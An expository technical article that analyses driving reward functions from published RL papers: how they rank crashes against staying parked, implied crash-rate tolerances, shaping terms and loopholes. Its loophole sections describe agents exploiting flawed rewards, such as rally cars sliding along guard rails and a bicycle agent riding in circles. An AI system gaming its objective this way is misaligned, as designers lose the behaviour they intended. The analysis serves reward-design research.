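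Time limits deserve more suspicion because they determine how much reward a parked car loses. In Cai's task, the simulation stops after 120 seconds, but training discards those runs, so running out of time is not really an outcome there, although Knox and colleagues treat it as one. Without a cut-off, the parked car would keep losing a point a second and would rank below the crash after about 39 minutes. Of the two passes, Cai's therefore depends on the auditors' assumption that an episode ends at the time limit. Isele's is safer because episodes in that paper do end when time runs out, and the limit would have to rise from 20 seconds to more than 202 to reverse the ranking.

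Toromanoff's reward function gives a parked car a quarter of a point per step, because a speed of zero is only 30 km/h below the desired speed on a scale of 40. The car's total reward therefore grows the longer it stays parked. Knox and colleagues end the episode after 10 seconds, in line with a rule in Toromanoff's paper against standing still for no reason, and at that point the crash still has the higher total. If the car could stay parked for four minutes, its total would be higher than the crash's.

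### A parked car that outscores an arrival

Whether the reward function from Wang's group ranks a crash above staying parked depends on one assumption. In this system, the learning agent chooses about once a second whether to speed up, slow down, change lanes or keep going. A conventional motion planner, running ten times a second, works out how to execute that choice.

Until the episode ends, the reward has three parts. The first subtracts the gap between the actual and desired speed, in m/s. The second subtracts 1 when the car is stationary and almost nothing when it is moving. The third rewards clearance from other vehicles, up to a maximum of 7.5 points when there are none within 20 metres. Arriving adds 100 points, while colliding or running out of time subtracts 50.

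Knox and colleagues hold the desired speed at 60 km/h, or 16.67 m/s, in all three trajectories, so the parked car is 16.67 m/s too slow at each of 360 steps. The second column below shows their calculation, and the third repeats it with a desired speed of zero.

| Part of the idle return | Desired speed 60 km/h | Desired speed 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed gap | 360 × (−16.67) = −6,001 | 0 |
| Standing still | 360 × (−1) = −360 | −360 |
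| Clearance | 360 × 7.5 = 2,700 | 2,700 |
| Running out of time | −50 | −50 |
| Return | −3,711 | 2,290 |

Zero is the better assumption for a parked car's speed-gap penalty. According to Wang and colleagues, speeding up or slowing down sets the desired speed a certain percentage above or below the car's current speed, and every other behaviour sets it equal to the current speed. Any percentage of zero is zero, so a stationary car's desired speed always equals its current speed.

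The survey's appendix describes the rule slightly differently, with each choice changing the previous desired speed by a fixed percentage. The agent would then have to choose "slow down" repeatedly to lower the desired speed. If each choice lowered it by 10 per cent, the penalties for the shrinking gap would total about 167 points, and the parked car would still finish above 2,100.

Staying parked now scores 2,290, arriving about 550 and crashing about 175. The function therefore ranks staying parked above crashing, as people would, and the number of functions that fail this comparison drops from seven to six. But it also ranks staying parked above arriving, which is a different and hardly less serious flaw.

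The clearance term causes this. It adds as much as 7.5 points per second whether or not the car is moving, and a parked car collects these points for six minutes, while a car driving at 60 km/h collects them for one. Passing traffic would reduce the parked car's total, but the parked car would have to lose nearly two-thirds of its clearance points before the 60 km/h drive scored higher.

A car earns the highest return by using up nearly all of its time and then arriving. If it drove at 12 km/h, it would arrive after 300 seconds with about 2,341 points, slightly more than it would get for staying parked.

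The trained agent showed none of this, completing 95 per cent of its test drives among traffic in one CARLA town and 88 per cent in another. Wang and colleagues started it from a policy that imitated human demonstrations, and an agent that begins by driving properly may never learn that dawdling earns more reward. Their code may also differ from the published formula.

### The objection that a perfect learner would arrive

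Success has the highest of the three returns in all nine functions, at least with the survey's own numbers. A perfect optimiser that could always arrive would therefore do so, and whether crashing ranks above staying parked would not affect its behaviour.

These functions also discourage crashes more than the size of the collision penalty suggests, because a collision ends the episode and the car loses the reward it would have earned on the rest of the route. For CARLA's halfway crash, that loss and the lane penalty total 502 points, even if the penalty for the damage itself is almost zero.

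Whether the objection succeeds depends on what counts as specifying a task. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* distinguishes a task defined by a set of acceptable behaviours from one defined by an ordering over behaviours or trajectories. All seven failures are errors if the designer needs the ordering. If the designer only needs the best behaviour to be acceptable, six of them may not matter, but the seventh still does, because Wang's reward function gives its highest return to dawdling.

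The order in which a reward function ranks a crash and staying parked matters whenever success is uncertain, as it was for these agents. In the conditions it had trained in, Dosovitskiy and colleagues' agent reached its destination in 89 per cent of episodes on straight, empty roads, 34 per cent on routes with one turn, and 7 per cent on full routes in traffic. Chen and colleagues' best agent reached the goal in 58 per cent of 50 trials. Another of their algorithms got its car into the roundabout 80 per cent of the time but never reached the goal. An agent like that can only choose among failures, so how the reward function ranks them is what matters. Toromanoff's training episodes had no successful endings.

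Under a reward function that fails this test, an agent that cannot yet reach its destination gets a higher return from driving until it crashes than from staying parked. The same is true of a better agent in conditions it can't handle, such as a snowstorm. In practice, an agent that drives might either arrive or crash, and even the two functions that pass this test favor driving when the risk of a crash is too high.

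Losing the rest of the route also deters crashes only weakly when little of the route is left. With the survey's damage figure, a car that crashes one metre short of CARLA's destination scores about 1,000 instead of 1,003. A car that crashes after 900 metres scores 901, while one that stops safely after 800 metres scores 800. Most people would choose the safe stop, and a competent driver could well face that choice when something blocks the road ahead.

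The objection is partly right, because failing the test does not explain why a particular agent crashes. Almost all of the best roundabout agent's failures were rear-end collisions. Chen and colleagues blame its input, which showed the movement of other vehicles only as a trail of fading boxes. Their explanation fits the returns, since arriving scores about twice as much as crashing halfway, so the agent had plenty to gain by braking. A larger collision penalty would not have helped it judge how fast the car in front was going.

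## Measuring how much crash risk a reward function accepts

Only two of the nine reward functions rank staying parked above a drive that is certain to end in a crash, but on real drives a crash is seldom certain. Someone who drives in a snowstorm will probably arrive safely but might not, so some people stay home. The third of the eight checks covers choices of this kind. The auditor calculates how likely a crash must be before the reward function ranks staying parked above driving, then compares that probability with the risks that people tolerate.

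### From a gamble to kilometres per collision

The check relies on continuity, one of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Someone who prefers arriving to staying parked, and staying parked to crashing, will set out if they are almost certain to arrive and stay parked if they are almost certain to crash. The indifference point, p, is the probability of arriving between these extremes at which they find setting out and staying parked equally good.

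For a reward function, Knox and colleagues find p by setting the return for staying parked equal to the expected return of the gamble:

G(idle) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Solving for p gives

p = (G(idle) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(crash))

A higher p means a stricter reward function. But a 1 per cent chance of crashing means one thing on a 20-metre crossing and another on a 100-kilometre trip, so Knox and colleagues convert p into a distance. At the indifference point, the car completes p/(1 − p) successful drives for every crash, and the drive that ends in the crash covers another half of the route:

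km per collision = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × route length in km

The ratio p/(1 − p) also equals (G(idle) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(idle)), which is the loss from a crash divided by the gain from an arrival, both relative to staying parked.

The same method works outside driving wherever an agent can choose between a safe default and a gamble. Knox and colleagues give the example of a video game player who can finish a level with a single action or first go after extra points and risk running out of time.

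The formula works only if an arrival scores higher than staying parked, and staying parked scores higher than a crash. The seven functions that rank a crash above staying parked have no indifference point, since under them even a drive that is sure to end in a crash beats not driving. On a different reading of Wang's paper, a parked car outscores an arrival, and its function has no indifference point because not driving beats even a drive that is sure to arrive. That leaves the functions from Isele's and Cai's groups.

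### One crash in six crossings

For Isele's intersection, Knox and colleagues assume a route six lanes wide, about 20 metres, that takes 4 seconds to cross. With five time steps a second, the undiscounted returns are:

- Success: 20 × (−0.01) + 1 = 0.8
- Crash: 10 × (−0.01) − 10 = −10.1
- Idle, over the full 20 seconds: 100 × (−0.01) = −1

The indifference point is therefore

p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 9.1 / 10.9 = 0.835

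and the distance is (0.835/0.165 + 0.5) × 0.02 = 0.11 km per collision. In other words, the reward function ranks crossing above waiting unless the car crashes in more than about one crossing in six. Discounting would shift this figure somewhat.

The time limit has a large effect on the result. At an occluded intersection the limit is 60 seconds, so a parked car's return falls to −3. With everything else unchanged, p drops to 0.65 and the distance per collision drops to 47 metres. A reward function that penalises waiting more heavily will rank worse gambles above waiting.

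Risk tolerance also matters for an agent that nearly always arrives. Each second of waiting lowers the return of Isele's car by 0.05 points, and crashing instead of arriving lowers it by 10.9. Saving one second therefore offsets an extra crash risk of 0.05/10.9, or about 1 in 220. A car that pulls out a second earlier each time, and crashes once more in every 300 crossings as a result, gets a higher average return than one that waits the extra second.

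### The strictest of the nine

The system from Cai's group, LeTS-Drive, steers a car through a crowd on a map 40 metres square. Knox and colleagues assume a 40-metre route and take the rest from Cai's published results, which give an average trip of 29.6 seconds with 18.2 accelerations. The car averages 1.35 metres per second, roughly walking pace. Arriving scores −31.4, staying parked for 120 seconds scores −120, and crashing halfway scores about −2,342:

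p = (−120 + 2,342) / (−31.4 + 2,342) = 0.962

This works out at 25.1 successful trips per crash, or (25.1 + 0.5) × 0.04 = 1.02 km per collision. The survey's final figure of 1.02 km is correct, although its misprinted crash return of −515.7 would give only 0.20 km.

That figure depends heavily on the time limit and the collision speed. Halving the time limit would raise it to 3.2 km, and doubling the limit would lower it to 0.42 km. A collision at 5 metres per second instead of 1.35 would raise it to about 11.5 km. The reward function is so far from a human standard that an error of this size doesn't matter.

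### How often people crash

Knox and colleagues compare these distances with those for three groups of US drivers: people aged 50 to 60, people aged 16 and 17, and drunk 16- and 17-year-olds. The crash rates for the first two groups come from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Rates of Motor Vehicle Crashes, Injuries, and Deaths* (2017), which combines national crash data for 2014 and 2015 with a survey of how far people drove. For the third, Knox and colleagues multiply the teenage crash rate by 37, the increase in risk that earlier research estimated for a blood alcohol concentration of 0.08 or more.

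| Drivers | Police-reported crashes per 100 million miles | Kilometres per crash |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–17, drunk (estimate) | 53,000 | 3,040 |
| Aged 16–17 | 1,432 | 112,400 |
| Aged 80 and over | 432 | 372,500 |
| Aged 50–59 | 315 | 510,900 |
| Aged 60–69 | 241 | 667,800 |

All nine reward functions rank driving above staying parked even if the car crashes more often than the drunk teenager. Cai's is the strictest, and it still ranks driving higher at a crash rate about 3,000 times the teenager's. The survey gives 2,000 times, which may come from leaving the teenager's distance in miles while the car's is in kilometres, since that would give about 1,850. The survey also says drivers aged 50 to 60 have the longest distance between collisions, but in the AAA Foundation's figures it is drivers in their sixties.

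The human figures are meant as very rough bounds on the risk that American society accepts. The law allows 16-year-olds to drive but forbids them to drive drunk, so the acceptable level presumably lies between 3,040 and 112,400 km per collision. The lower bound is a lenient test of the reward functions, because the law also forbids drunk driving by people in their fifties, who would crash about once every 13,800 km if drink multiplied their risk by 37 as well. The upper bound may be too low, since society may tolerate teenage crashes partly because everyone has to learn at some point.

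Other sources give quite different human crash rates. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya et al., 2025) cites 800,000 km per police-reported crash for the United States and 24,800 km for San Francisco. Police reports leave out many minor bumps, whereas a simulator can register every contact. But no plausible benchmark closes the gap, since even the San Francisco figure divided by 37 is 670 km, hundreds of times the distance for Cai's reward function.

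A more serious problem is that kilometres per collision counts every collision equally, whether it dents a bumper or kills somebody. In data from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, drivers aged 80 and over have less than a third of the teenagers' crash rate, but slightly more fatal crashes per mile (3.85 per 100 million miles against 3.75). Most of that reflects older people's frailty in a crash, not worse driving. Still, an auditor would judge the older drivers to be three times as safe as the teenagers by collisions alone, but about equally safe by deaths alone.

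Cai's penalty rises with speed, so it at least separates a nudge from a violent impact. The more recent *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) also uses a collision penalty that rises with speed. It is proportional to 1 + 0.1v, with v in metres per second, so a crash at 20 metres per second is penalised three times as heavily as one at a standstill. For reward functions like these, a single figure for kilometres per collision holds only at the speed the auditor assumed.

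### The penalty that a human standard implies

The calculation also runs backwards. An auditor can start from an acceptable crash rate and work out the collision penalty that would produce it.

Take CARLA's reward function, under which a crash halfway scores 501 before any penalty for damage, an arrival 1,003 and a parked car 0. Subtracting a penalty C from the crash return gives p/(1 − p) = (C − 501)/1,003. If the target is D kilometres per collision, then D = (C − 501)/1,003 + 0.5, which rearranges to

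C = 501 + 1,003 × (D − 0.5)

For the average 16- or 17-year-old, D is 112,400 and C is about 113 million points. C would have to be about 3 million to match the drunk teenager and about 512 million to match drivers in their fifties. The published function subtracts roughly 50 points for a hard crash.

The formula implies that the penalty should roughly equal the reward the car earns over the distance it is supposed to drive between crashes. CARLA's car earns about 1,000 points per kilometre, so its penalty has to be about 1,000 times that distance in kilometres. If a kilometre of travel were worth a dollar to the passenger, the penalty of 113 million would be equivalent to about $112,000 per crash. This is less extreme than it looks, since a quarter of the teenagers' police-reported crashes injure somebody.

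Isele's formula needs a similar correction. Matching the average teenage driver's crash risk on a 20-metre crossing would require raising the collision penalty from 10 points to about 10 million, while keeping the reward for arriving at 1.

### Would the car ever move?

Knox and colleagues anticipate the objection that penalties this large could prevent an agent from learning to drive. Early in training, an agent crashes constantly. With a large enough penalty, the algorithm may correctly learn that its current policy is too dangerous to use, and settle on standing still. A stationary car gathers no experience of driving, so it may never improve.

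Suppose, for example, that a CARLA agent improves from one collision per kilometre to one per 100 km. With a penalty of 113 million per collision, it still loses an average of more than a million points per kilometre, while a parked car loses nothing. Driving half as far would raise its return about as much as halving its crash rate, and is much easier to learn.

Learning would also become harder as the car got safer, because crashes would be rarer. At 60 km/h, a car with the average teenage driver's crash rate would crash about once every 1,870 hours, or 67 million steps of a tenth of a second. The algorithm would have to estimate the value of careful driving from a few very large penalties among tens of millions of small rewards.

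Knox and colleagues suggest two ways to keep a large collision penalty from teaching the car to stop. Training can begin with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or with a small collision weight that rises gradually to its true value as the agent improves. They argue against keeping the weight low permanently because the penalty that discourages crashes without stopping the car depends on how well the car currently drives, so a weight that suits a beginner will be too low later. The true reward function describes the task, which doesn't change as the driver gets better. They would therefore set the true penalty first and treat any early reduction as temporary shaping. Once the reduction ends, the best policies are the same as they would have been without it.

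This guarantee applies only to the best policies, not to the one the agent has learned. If the penalty reaches its full value too early, standing still becomes the better choice again, and the gradual increase has only delayed the problem. The formula for C shows how fast the penalty could safely rise. For a CARLA agent that averages 10 km between collisions, the penalty can reach about 10,000 before staying parked scores higher. For one that averages 100 km, it can reach about 100,000. A schedule would therefore have to follow the agent's measured crash rate, because a fixed timetable could easily raise the penalty faster than the agent improves.

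The survey tested neither reply. Knox and colleagues list a practical demonstration among the directions for future work.

### What recent training runs show

Researchers have since raised penalties gradually, though on a much smaller scale than a human standard would require. In *MILER*, Steinecker, Trescher and colleagues (2026) trained an off-road driving agent on a billion simulated steps. Over the first 2 per cent of training, they linearly increased the penalties for collisions, unsafe speeds and jerky driving to their full values, partly to keep the agent from settling on "the trivial solution of remaining stationary".

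The trained agent did move, driving two real vehicles for a total of 17.3 km on a test track without human intervention, at up to 33.6 km/h. But Steinecker and colleagues did not train a version without the gradual increase for comparison. They also ended an episode whenever the car stood still, which alone removes much of the incentive to park. And the distance is too short to distinguish a careful driver from the drunk teenager, who would usually drive 17.3 km without a collision.

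A comparison does exist for highway traffic. Qiu, Saviolo and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation*, raised the penalties for collisions and for leaving the road to 2.69 times their initial values while phasing out a reward for progress. They tested the agents on 512 real highway scenes that had played no part in training:

| | With gradual changes | Without |
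|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal without causing a collision | 96.3% | 83.9% |
| Collided with another vehicle | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| Hit the edge of the road | 1.2% | 7.8% |

The result is encouraging, but the version with gradual changes also added denser traffic and more lane changes late in training, so the penalties may explain only part of the improvement. The final penalty is still mild. Counting only the goal and collision terms, a crash subtracts 2.69 points and reaching the goal adds up to 3.3, so the reward function ranks driving above doing nothing even when crashes slightly outnumber successes.

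Other designers penalise standing still directly. *CORAL* (2026) describes an urban driving agent that loses points while it idles, with reward weights that change between training stages. An idling penalty may well get the car moving, but like Isele's longer time limit, it lowers the return for staying parked, and so lowers the chance of success needed for driving to score better than parking. Unless the designer removes the idling penalty at the end or raises the collision penalty to compensate, the car moves because driving now scores better even at a higher risk of crashing.

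Starting from a competent policy has also been tested with a mild crash penalty. *CorrectionPlanner* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to improve a planner beyond the expert demonstrations it learned from. The reward for a drive is the share of progress made if there is no collision, and −1 if there is one. A crash therefore scores lower than staying parked, which was not true of most of the surveyed functions. But the indifference point is still 0.5, or one crash for every completed drive. Even with this penalty, the paper warns that a planner may creep along very slowly to avoid collisions, so caution and progress conflict at penalties far below the millions.

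A lenient reward function does not necessarily produce reckless driving. Cornelisse and colleagues gave each simulated car 1 point for reaching its goal and subtracted 0.75 for each collision or departure from the road. A collision did not end the episode, so a car that hit another and then reached its goal still scored 0.25, more than a car that never moved. In 10,000 unseen traffic scenes, 99.8 per cent of the cars reached their goals and only 0.44 per cent collided. Reaching the goal without a penalty scored the most, and the agents learned to do so nearly every time. They still crashed about once every 30 minutes, far more often than people do.

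Gigaflow, which has the strongest safety record among these systems, also used small crash penalties. Its simulated cars learn by driving among copies of themselves, and they went more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents, counting both collisions and departures from the road. Sisask and colleagues later modelled their reward function on Gigaflow's. In their version, a car earns 0.25 points for each waypoint, and waypoints are about five seconds apart. Even at the highest collision weight, a car that crashes at 10 metres per second loses only 2 points, about what it earns from waypoints in 40 seconds.

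Driving would easily be worthwhile for a policy with that record under the strict version of CARLA's function, because it would earn about 1,000 points per kilometre and lose at most about 38 to the 113-million-point penalty. Designers might train with a mild penalty and use the true one to decide whether the result is fit to drive. However, the 3 million kilometres were driven in traffic made up of Gigaflow's own agents. The policy still collided with other cars on two of three CARLA benchmarks, where other software controls the surrounding traffic.

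## Finding shaping terms and the loopholes they open

The first of the eight checks looks for shaping terms, which reward or penalise a way of driving instead of an outcome. For example, a penalty for standing still may get a simulated car moving, but people mind arriving late, not a stationary car as such. A reward function with a shaping term fails the check unless its designers have used a shaping method that is proven to keep the best policy the same, or have argued persuasively that their term does so.

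Knox and colleagues are confident that 13 of the 19 papers contain shaping and four do not, and they consider the other two arguable. Eight of the 13 are focus papers. None of those eight separated its shaping from its true reward or discussed whether the shaping was safe. Two of them, from Jaritz's and Toromanoff's groups, acknowledged using shaping, but only Jaritz's discussed any harm from it. Three of the eight (Chen's, Huegle's and Wang's) reported their agents' returns. Without returns, a reader can't easily tell whether an agent that crashes often has failed to learn or has learned the behavior its reward function favors.

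The two focus papers without shaping, Isele's and Cai's, are also the only two whose reward functions rank staying parked above a crash. Deleting the shaping from the other seven would not always help. CARLA's function gives a halfway crash 501 points, and without the penalty for overlapping the opposite lane it would give 503. Nearly all of those points come from progress, which is a genuine objective but has too much weight relative to collisions.

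### Hints that penalise good driving

Each of these terms encourages something good drivers usually do, but for each it is easy to think of a situation where a good driver would do the opposite.

| Behaviour that the term encourages | When a good driver would do otherwise |
|---|---|
| Keeping to the centre of the lane | Moving over to give a cyclist room |
| Not changing lanes | Getting away from a driver who is swerving |
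| Overtaking | Staying behind a slow lorry just before the exit |
| Steering straight | Following the curve of a roundabout |
| Entering a junction promptly when it is the car's turn | Waiting for somebody who has ignored the stop sign |
| Keeping the turn signal off | Signalling a turn |

The harm a shaping term does depends on its weight. Chen's function penalises steering even on a roundabout, but a steering angle of 0.3 radians subtracts only 0.045 points from a step that earns about 5 for speed. Toromanoff's penalty for leaving the planned path is much heavier. Moving one metre aside for a cyclist loses 0.25 points per step, or 2.5 points a second, while hitting the cyclist subtracts a single point. The collision also ends the episode, so the agent still has a reason to avoid it, but the formula heavily penalises leaving the cyclist a wide gap.

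The most damaging shaping term in the sample may be the reward for clearance from other vehicles in Wang's function. If a parked car's desired speed is zero, this term raises its return to 2,290, compared with about 550 for arriving. Without the term, arriving scores about 100, crashing −50 and staying parked −410. Arriving is then the best outcome, but crashing beats staying parked because the parked car loses a point every second for standing still. If that penalty is also removed, crashing and staying parked tie at −50, because the function penalises a collision and running out of time equally. This is a simpler fault, which the designers could have corrected directly.

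### Trading one attribute for another

True attributes can also conflict. A term for fuel cost discourages hard acceleration, even when accelerating would avoid a collision. Knox and colleagues argue that trading one true attribute against another can improve the drive as a whole, so a designer may want the agent to do it. With sensible weights, saving a few cents' worth of fuel would almost never outweigh a collision.

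If U is the true return and S is the total shaping reward, training maximises U + S. A change in driving that lowers U by 1 and raises S by 2 therefore counts as an improvement, even though the driving is worse by the designer's own standard. Without shaping, any change that raises the total also raises U, even if it trades some comfort for an earlier arrival. Knox and colleagues connect this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. They also warn that shaping can visibly speed up learning while lowering the best performance the agent can reach, and that the lower performance may go unnoticed.

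The argument depends on the true attributes having the right weights. In CARLA's reward function, 500 metres of progress makes up for a crash, which is a bad trade even though both are true attributes. A better weight would fix that, whereas a shaping term should have zero weight in the true return.

### Shaping that cancels out

In the best-known example of shaping gone wrong, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm (1998) rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to a short chain of states in which every move carries a penalty of 1 point and every move forward earns a bonus of 3. As in the grid world, the agent scores highest by never reaching the goal.

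Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is usually a rough guess at how promising the state is. For a move from state s to state s', the shaping reward is

F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

The agent gains points by moving to a more promising state and loses them again by moving back.

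Suppose a car drives from home to a bridge and from the bridge to the office, where the trip ends. Each move has a true reward of −1. Let the potentials be −6 at home, −3 at the bridge and 0 at the office, with γ = 1. Each move forward then earns a shaping reward of 3, and the move from the bridge back home earns −3.

| Route | True return | With +3 for each move forward | With potential-based shaping |
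|---|---|---|---|
| Home, bridge, office | −2 | 4 | 4 |
| The same, going back home once on the way | −4 | 5 | 2 |
| The same, going back home twice | −6 | 6 | 0 |

The plain bonus reverses the ranking. Potential-based shaping adds 6 points to every route, so it doesn't change the ranking. This also holds with discounting. If γ is 0.9, the two forward moves earn 3.3 and 3 points and the move back loses 2.4, but the discounted shaping rewards still add up to 6 on every route.

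The reason is that each potential along the way enters the sum twice, once with a plus sign on arrival in a state and once with a minus sign on departure. Over a run of T steps, everything in between cancels:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the final potential is zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This term depends on the starting state, not on the agent's actions, so it cannot change the ranking of policies, even if the potentials are badly wrong. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) takes advantage of this by building the potentials with a model trained on images and text.

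Textbooks advise designers to put their knowledge of good behaviour into the agent's starting policy or initial value estimates rather than into the reward. Potential-based shaping has nearly the same effect as setting those initial estimates. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, describes a 2003 proof that a simple learner with this shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial value estimates equal the potentials.

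### When the guarantee holds

The cancellation depends on a few conditions:

- The potential must depend only on the state, and the shaping formula must use the same γ as the return.
- In a task with episodes, every state that ends one must have a potential of zero.
- In a task without an end, γ must be below 1 and the potentials must stay within fixed bounds, so that the leftover term shrinks to nothing.
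- With γ = 1, Klassen also assumes that every policy eventually reaches the end of the task.

Designers can easily overlook the condition about final states. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the agent gives back a state's potential on its next move, but there is no move after the last state. The last state's potential therefore stays in the return and can change which policy is best.

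The progress and speed terms in CARLA's reward function give points for changes in a quantity, as potential-based shaping does, but the car keeps the points when the episode ends. If the designers had treated both terms as shaping and given every final state a potential of zero, a car that crashed halfway would have lost the 503 points it had earned from them and scored −2 or less, below the parked car's 0. A car that arrived would also have lost its points from these terms, so the function would have needed a separate reward for reaching the destination.

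The sidewalk term has the opposite problem. Its penalty cancels once the car is back on the road, so it can't reflect that keeping off the sidewalk matters for the whole drive. Cancelling would be fine if the term were only a hint.

*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that when potentials are zero at the end of an episode and only the goal earns a reward, every failed run has the same return. The paper gives up the guarantee in exchange for faster learning. For driving, the true reward must itself distinguish a crash from a parked car, because shaping with zero final potentials can't.

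Ng and colleagues also proved that if the designer knows nothing about how the environment works, potential-based terms are the only added rewards certain to preserve the best policies. Another kind of hint may be harmless in a particular task, but to pass the check, its designer has to give a persuasive argument for why it is.

The guarantee still holds if potentials change during training, provided that the shaping reward for each move uses the old potential for the state the agent leaves and the new potential for the state it enters. Bahrpeyma warns that an algorithm that learns from stored experience breaks this rule if it later updates only one of the two potentials. A 2015 method was meant to convert any reward into potential-based form, but *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that later work found it could change the best policy. That work also proposed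 shrinking the shaping rewards to zero by the end of training.

The theorem also guarantees little about learning. Knox notes that people often forget it assumes a tabular learner, which stores a separate value for every state. Driving agents mostly use neural networks, which estimate values for states they have never visited. Shaping still leaves the best policies unchanged in theory, but the network may not find them. This may partly explain why, according to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful reinforcement learning in robotics has used simpler shaping with no guarantee.

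### Editing a bad drive

The fourth check is for loopholes, meaning bad behaviour that raises an agent's return. Many researchers call this reward hacking. Knox and colleagues dislike the term because it blames the agent for correctly optimising a flawed reward function.

The check starts with an undesirable behaviour that a trained agent repeats. The auditor estimates the return of a run that contains the behaviour, edits the run as little as possible to remove it, and estimates the return again. If the original run has the higher return, the reward function probably has a loophole.

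For the bicycle, the auditor would compare a ride that includes a lap with the same ride without it. If the goal is far away, a lap with a radius of 20 to 50 metres takes the bicycle 40 to 100 metres closer to the goal and then back again. The agent earns reward on the approach and loses none on the way back, so the ride with the lap scores higher. CARLA's progress term closes this loophole because a car that drives away from its destination loses the points it gained.

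Chen's function has a smaller loophole. It rewards speed regardless of progress along the route and allows the car to stray up to 2 metres from that route. A car that weaves enough to lengthen the 125-metre route by 5 per cent spends longer at the speed that earns the most reward and gains about 61 points. The steering penalty would offset only about 12 of those points, even if the steering angle were 0.3 radians throughout. This is a prediction from the formula, and an agent may never learn to weave this way.

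Knox and colleagues saw no blatant loopholes in the driving papers, perhaps because designers who tune by trial and error catch them. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that it is impractical to check by hand whether a driving reward encourages bad behaviour. It calls for an automatic framework for validating reward functions and suggests existing methods for generating critical traffic scenarios as a first step. Comparing one observed drive with an edited version takes only a little arithmetic, though the review is right that nobody can rule out every loophole by hand.

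### The rally cars that kept to the middle

The survey's one example of a loophole that an agent learned comes from a rally game. Jaritz, de Charette and colleagues (2018), in *End-to-End Race Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used this reward at every frame:

r = v(cos α − d)

Here v is the car's speed, α the angle between the car and the road, and d the distance from the middle of the road. An earlier reward function had no d. Cars trained on it slid along the guard rail, which runs parallel to the road and so keeps α near zero. Jaritz and colleagues added the distance penalty to stop this, and compared the two versions on a single track:

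| | Without the distance penalty | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions with objects per kilometre | 9.2 | 2.3 |
| Average speed | 106.3 km/h | 91.4 km/h |

The penalty worked, but the cars did not learn to take turns on the inside as a racing driver would. Jaritz and colleagues say this is because the network lacks anticipation and the car always tries to stay in the centre.

The formula supports the second explanation. Speed added up over time is distance, so without discounting, a car that cuts to the inside of a bend to get through sooner gains no reward from its extra speed and loses some for leaving the centre. Discounting gives earlier reward more value, but the penalty is still hard to overcome. If d averages 0.3, the car earns 0.7v per frame and has to go 43 per cent faster than it would in the centre to collect reward at the same rate. The formula may not be the whole cause, though,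 since an agent that can't anticipate a bend might miss the inside line under any reward function.

Jaritz and colleagues also tried a version that penalises distance only once the car has left the road. This version doesn't penalise the inside line, but it performed worst of the three with a distance term, behind the one that discouraged the best racing line. They suspect that a penalty that stays flat across the road gives the learning algorithm too little information.

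Whether the centring term is worth including depends on the goal. In a race, the score is the finishing time, and at those average speeds the cars with the penalty take about five and a half seconds longer per kilometre. For someone who wants to transfer the method to real roads, as Jaritz and colleagues eventually do, reducing collisions to a quarter is well worth the lost time.

### When nobody has written down the true reward

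For everyday driving, unlike the rally game, the auditor has no known true reward to compare terms with when deciding which ones are hints. Knox and colleagues admit that this decision is subjective. One of their two arguable cases involves a low-level controller that receives a command to be in a certain lane and loses points for its distance from the lane's centre. The penalty could count as true reward, because staying in the lane is the controller's whole job. But the command doesn't require it to be perfectly centred, and Knox and colleagues lean towards calling the term shaping.

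Their classification isn't entirely consistent. They hesitate over a reward for keeping right because some US states require it by law. Yet they confidently class a penalty for overlapping the opposite lane as shaping, although traffic law generally forbids driving on the wrong side and they list obeying the law as an objective. They also treat Cai's penalty for acceleration as a measure of smoothness but Chen's penalty for steering as a hint, although sharp steering is uncomfortable too. The total would probably still be 13 under a more lenient reading. If overlapping the opposite lane were a true attribute, Liang's function would still penalise steering against the route command, and CARLA's would still reward a car for gaining speed.

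An auditor can make deciding whether a lane-centring term is shaping less arbitrary by imagining two drives with the same arrival time, comfort, safety and legality, one in the centre of the lane and the other half a metre to the side. If the designer has no preference between them, the term is shaping. A paper's evaluation often gives another clue. Dosovitskiy and colleagues judged their CARLA agent by completed trips and the distance between infractions, which is probably closer to what they wanted than the reward they trained it on. Knox and colleagues recommend using the true return as the main performance measure where possible.

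Knox advises designers to write an aligned reward function with no shaping, put any shaping rewards in a separate function, and plot both returns during training. If the shaped return keeps rising while the true return stalls or falls, the agent is learning to collect shaping rewards. Keeping the functions separate also lets designers discount them differently. The three focus papers that reported returns couldn't make this comparison because each used a single function that mixed the two.

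Designers may also be able to drop most shaping terms. According to *CaRL*, early driving agents with simple rewards succeeded only on empty roads, so designers began adding terms for speed, position, orientation and comfort. An agent trained on *CaRL*'s route-completion reward beat two earlier systems, Roach and Think2Drive, by 42 and 57 points in driving score on a CARLA benchmark. This simple reward works better with larger batches of experience, so a group with little computing power might still need the shaping terms.

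## How discounting, time steps and clipping change what a reward function prefers

The returns compared so far are undiscounted sums, but all of the ten focus papers except Cai's trained their agents with a discount factor below 1. Discounting can reverse a reward function's ranking of two drives, and so can changing the length of a time step or capping the size of each reward. Some learning algorithms cap rewards automatically.

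### The discount as objective or training aid

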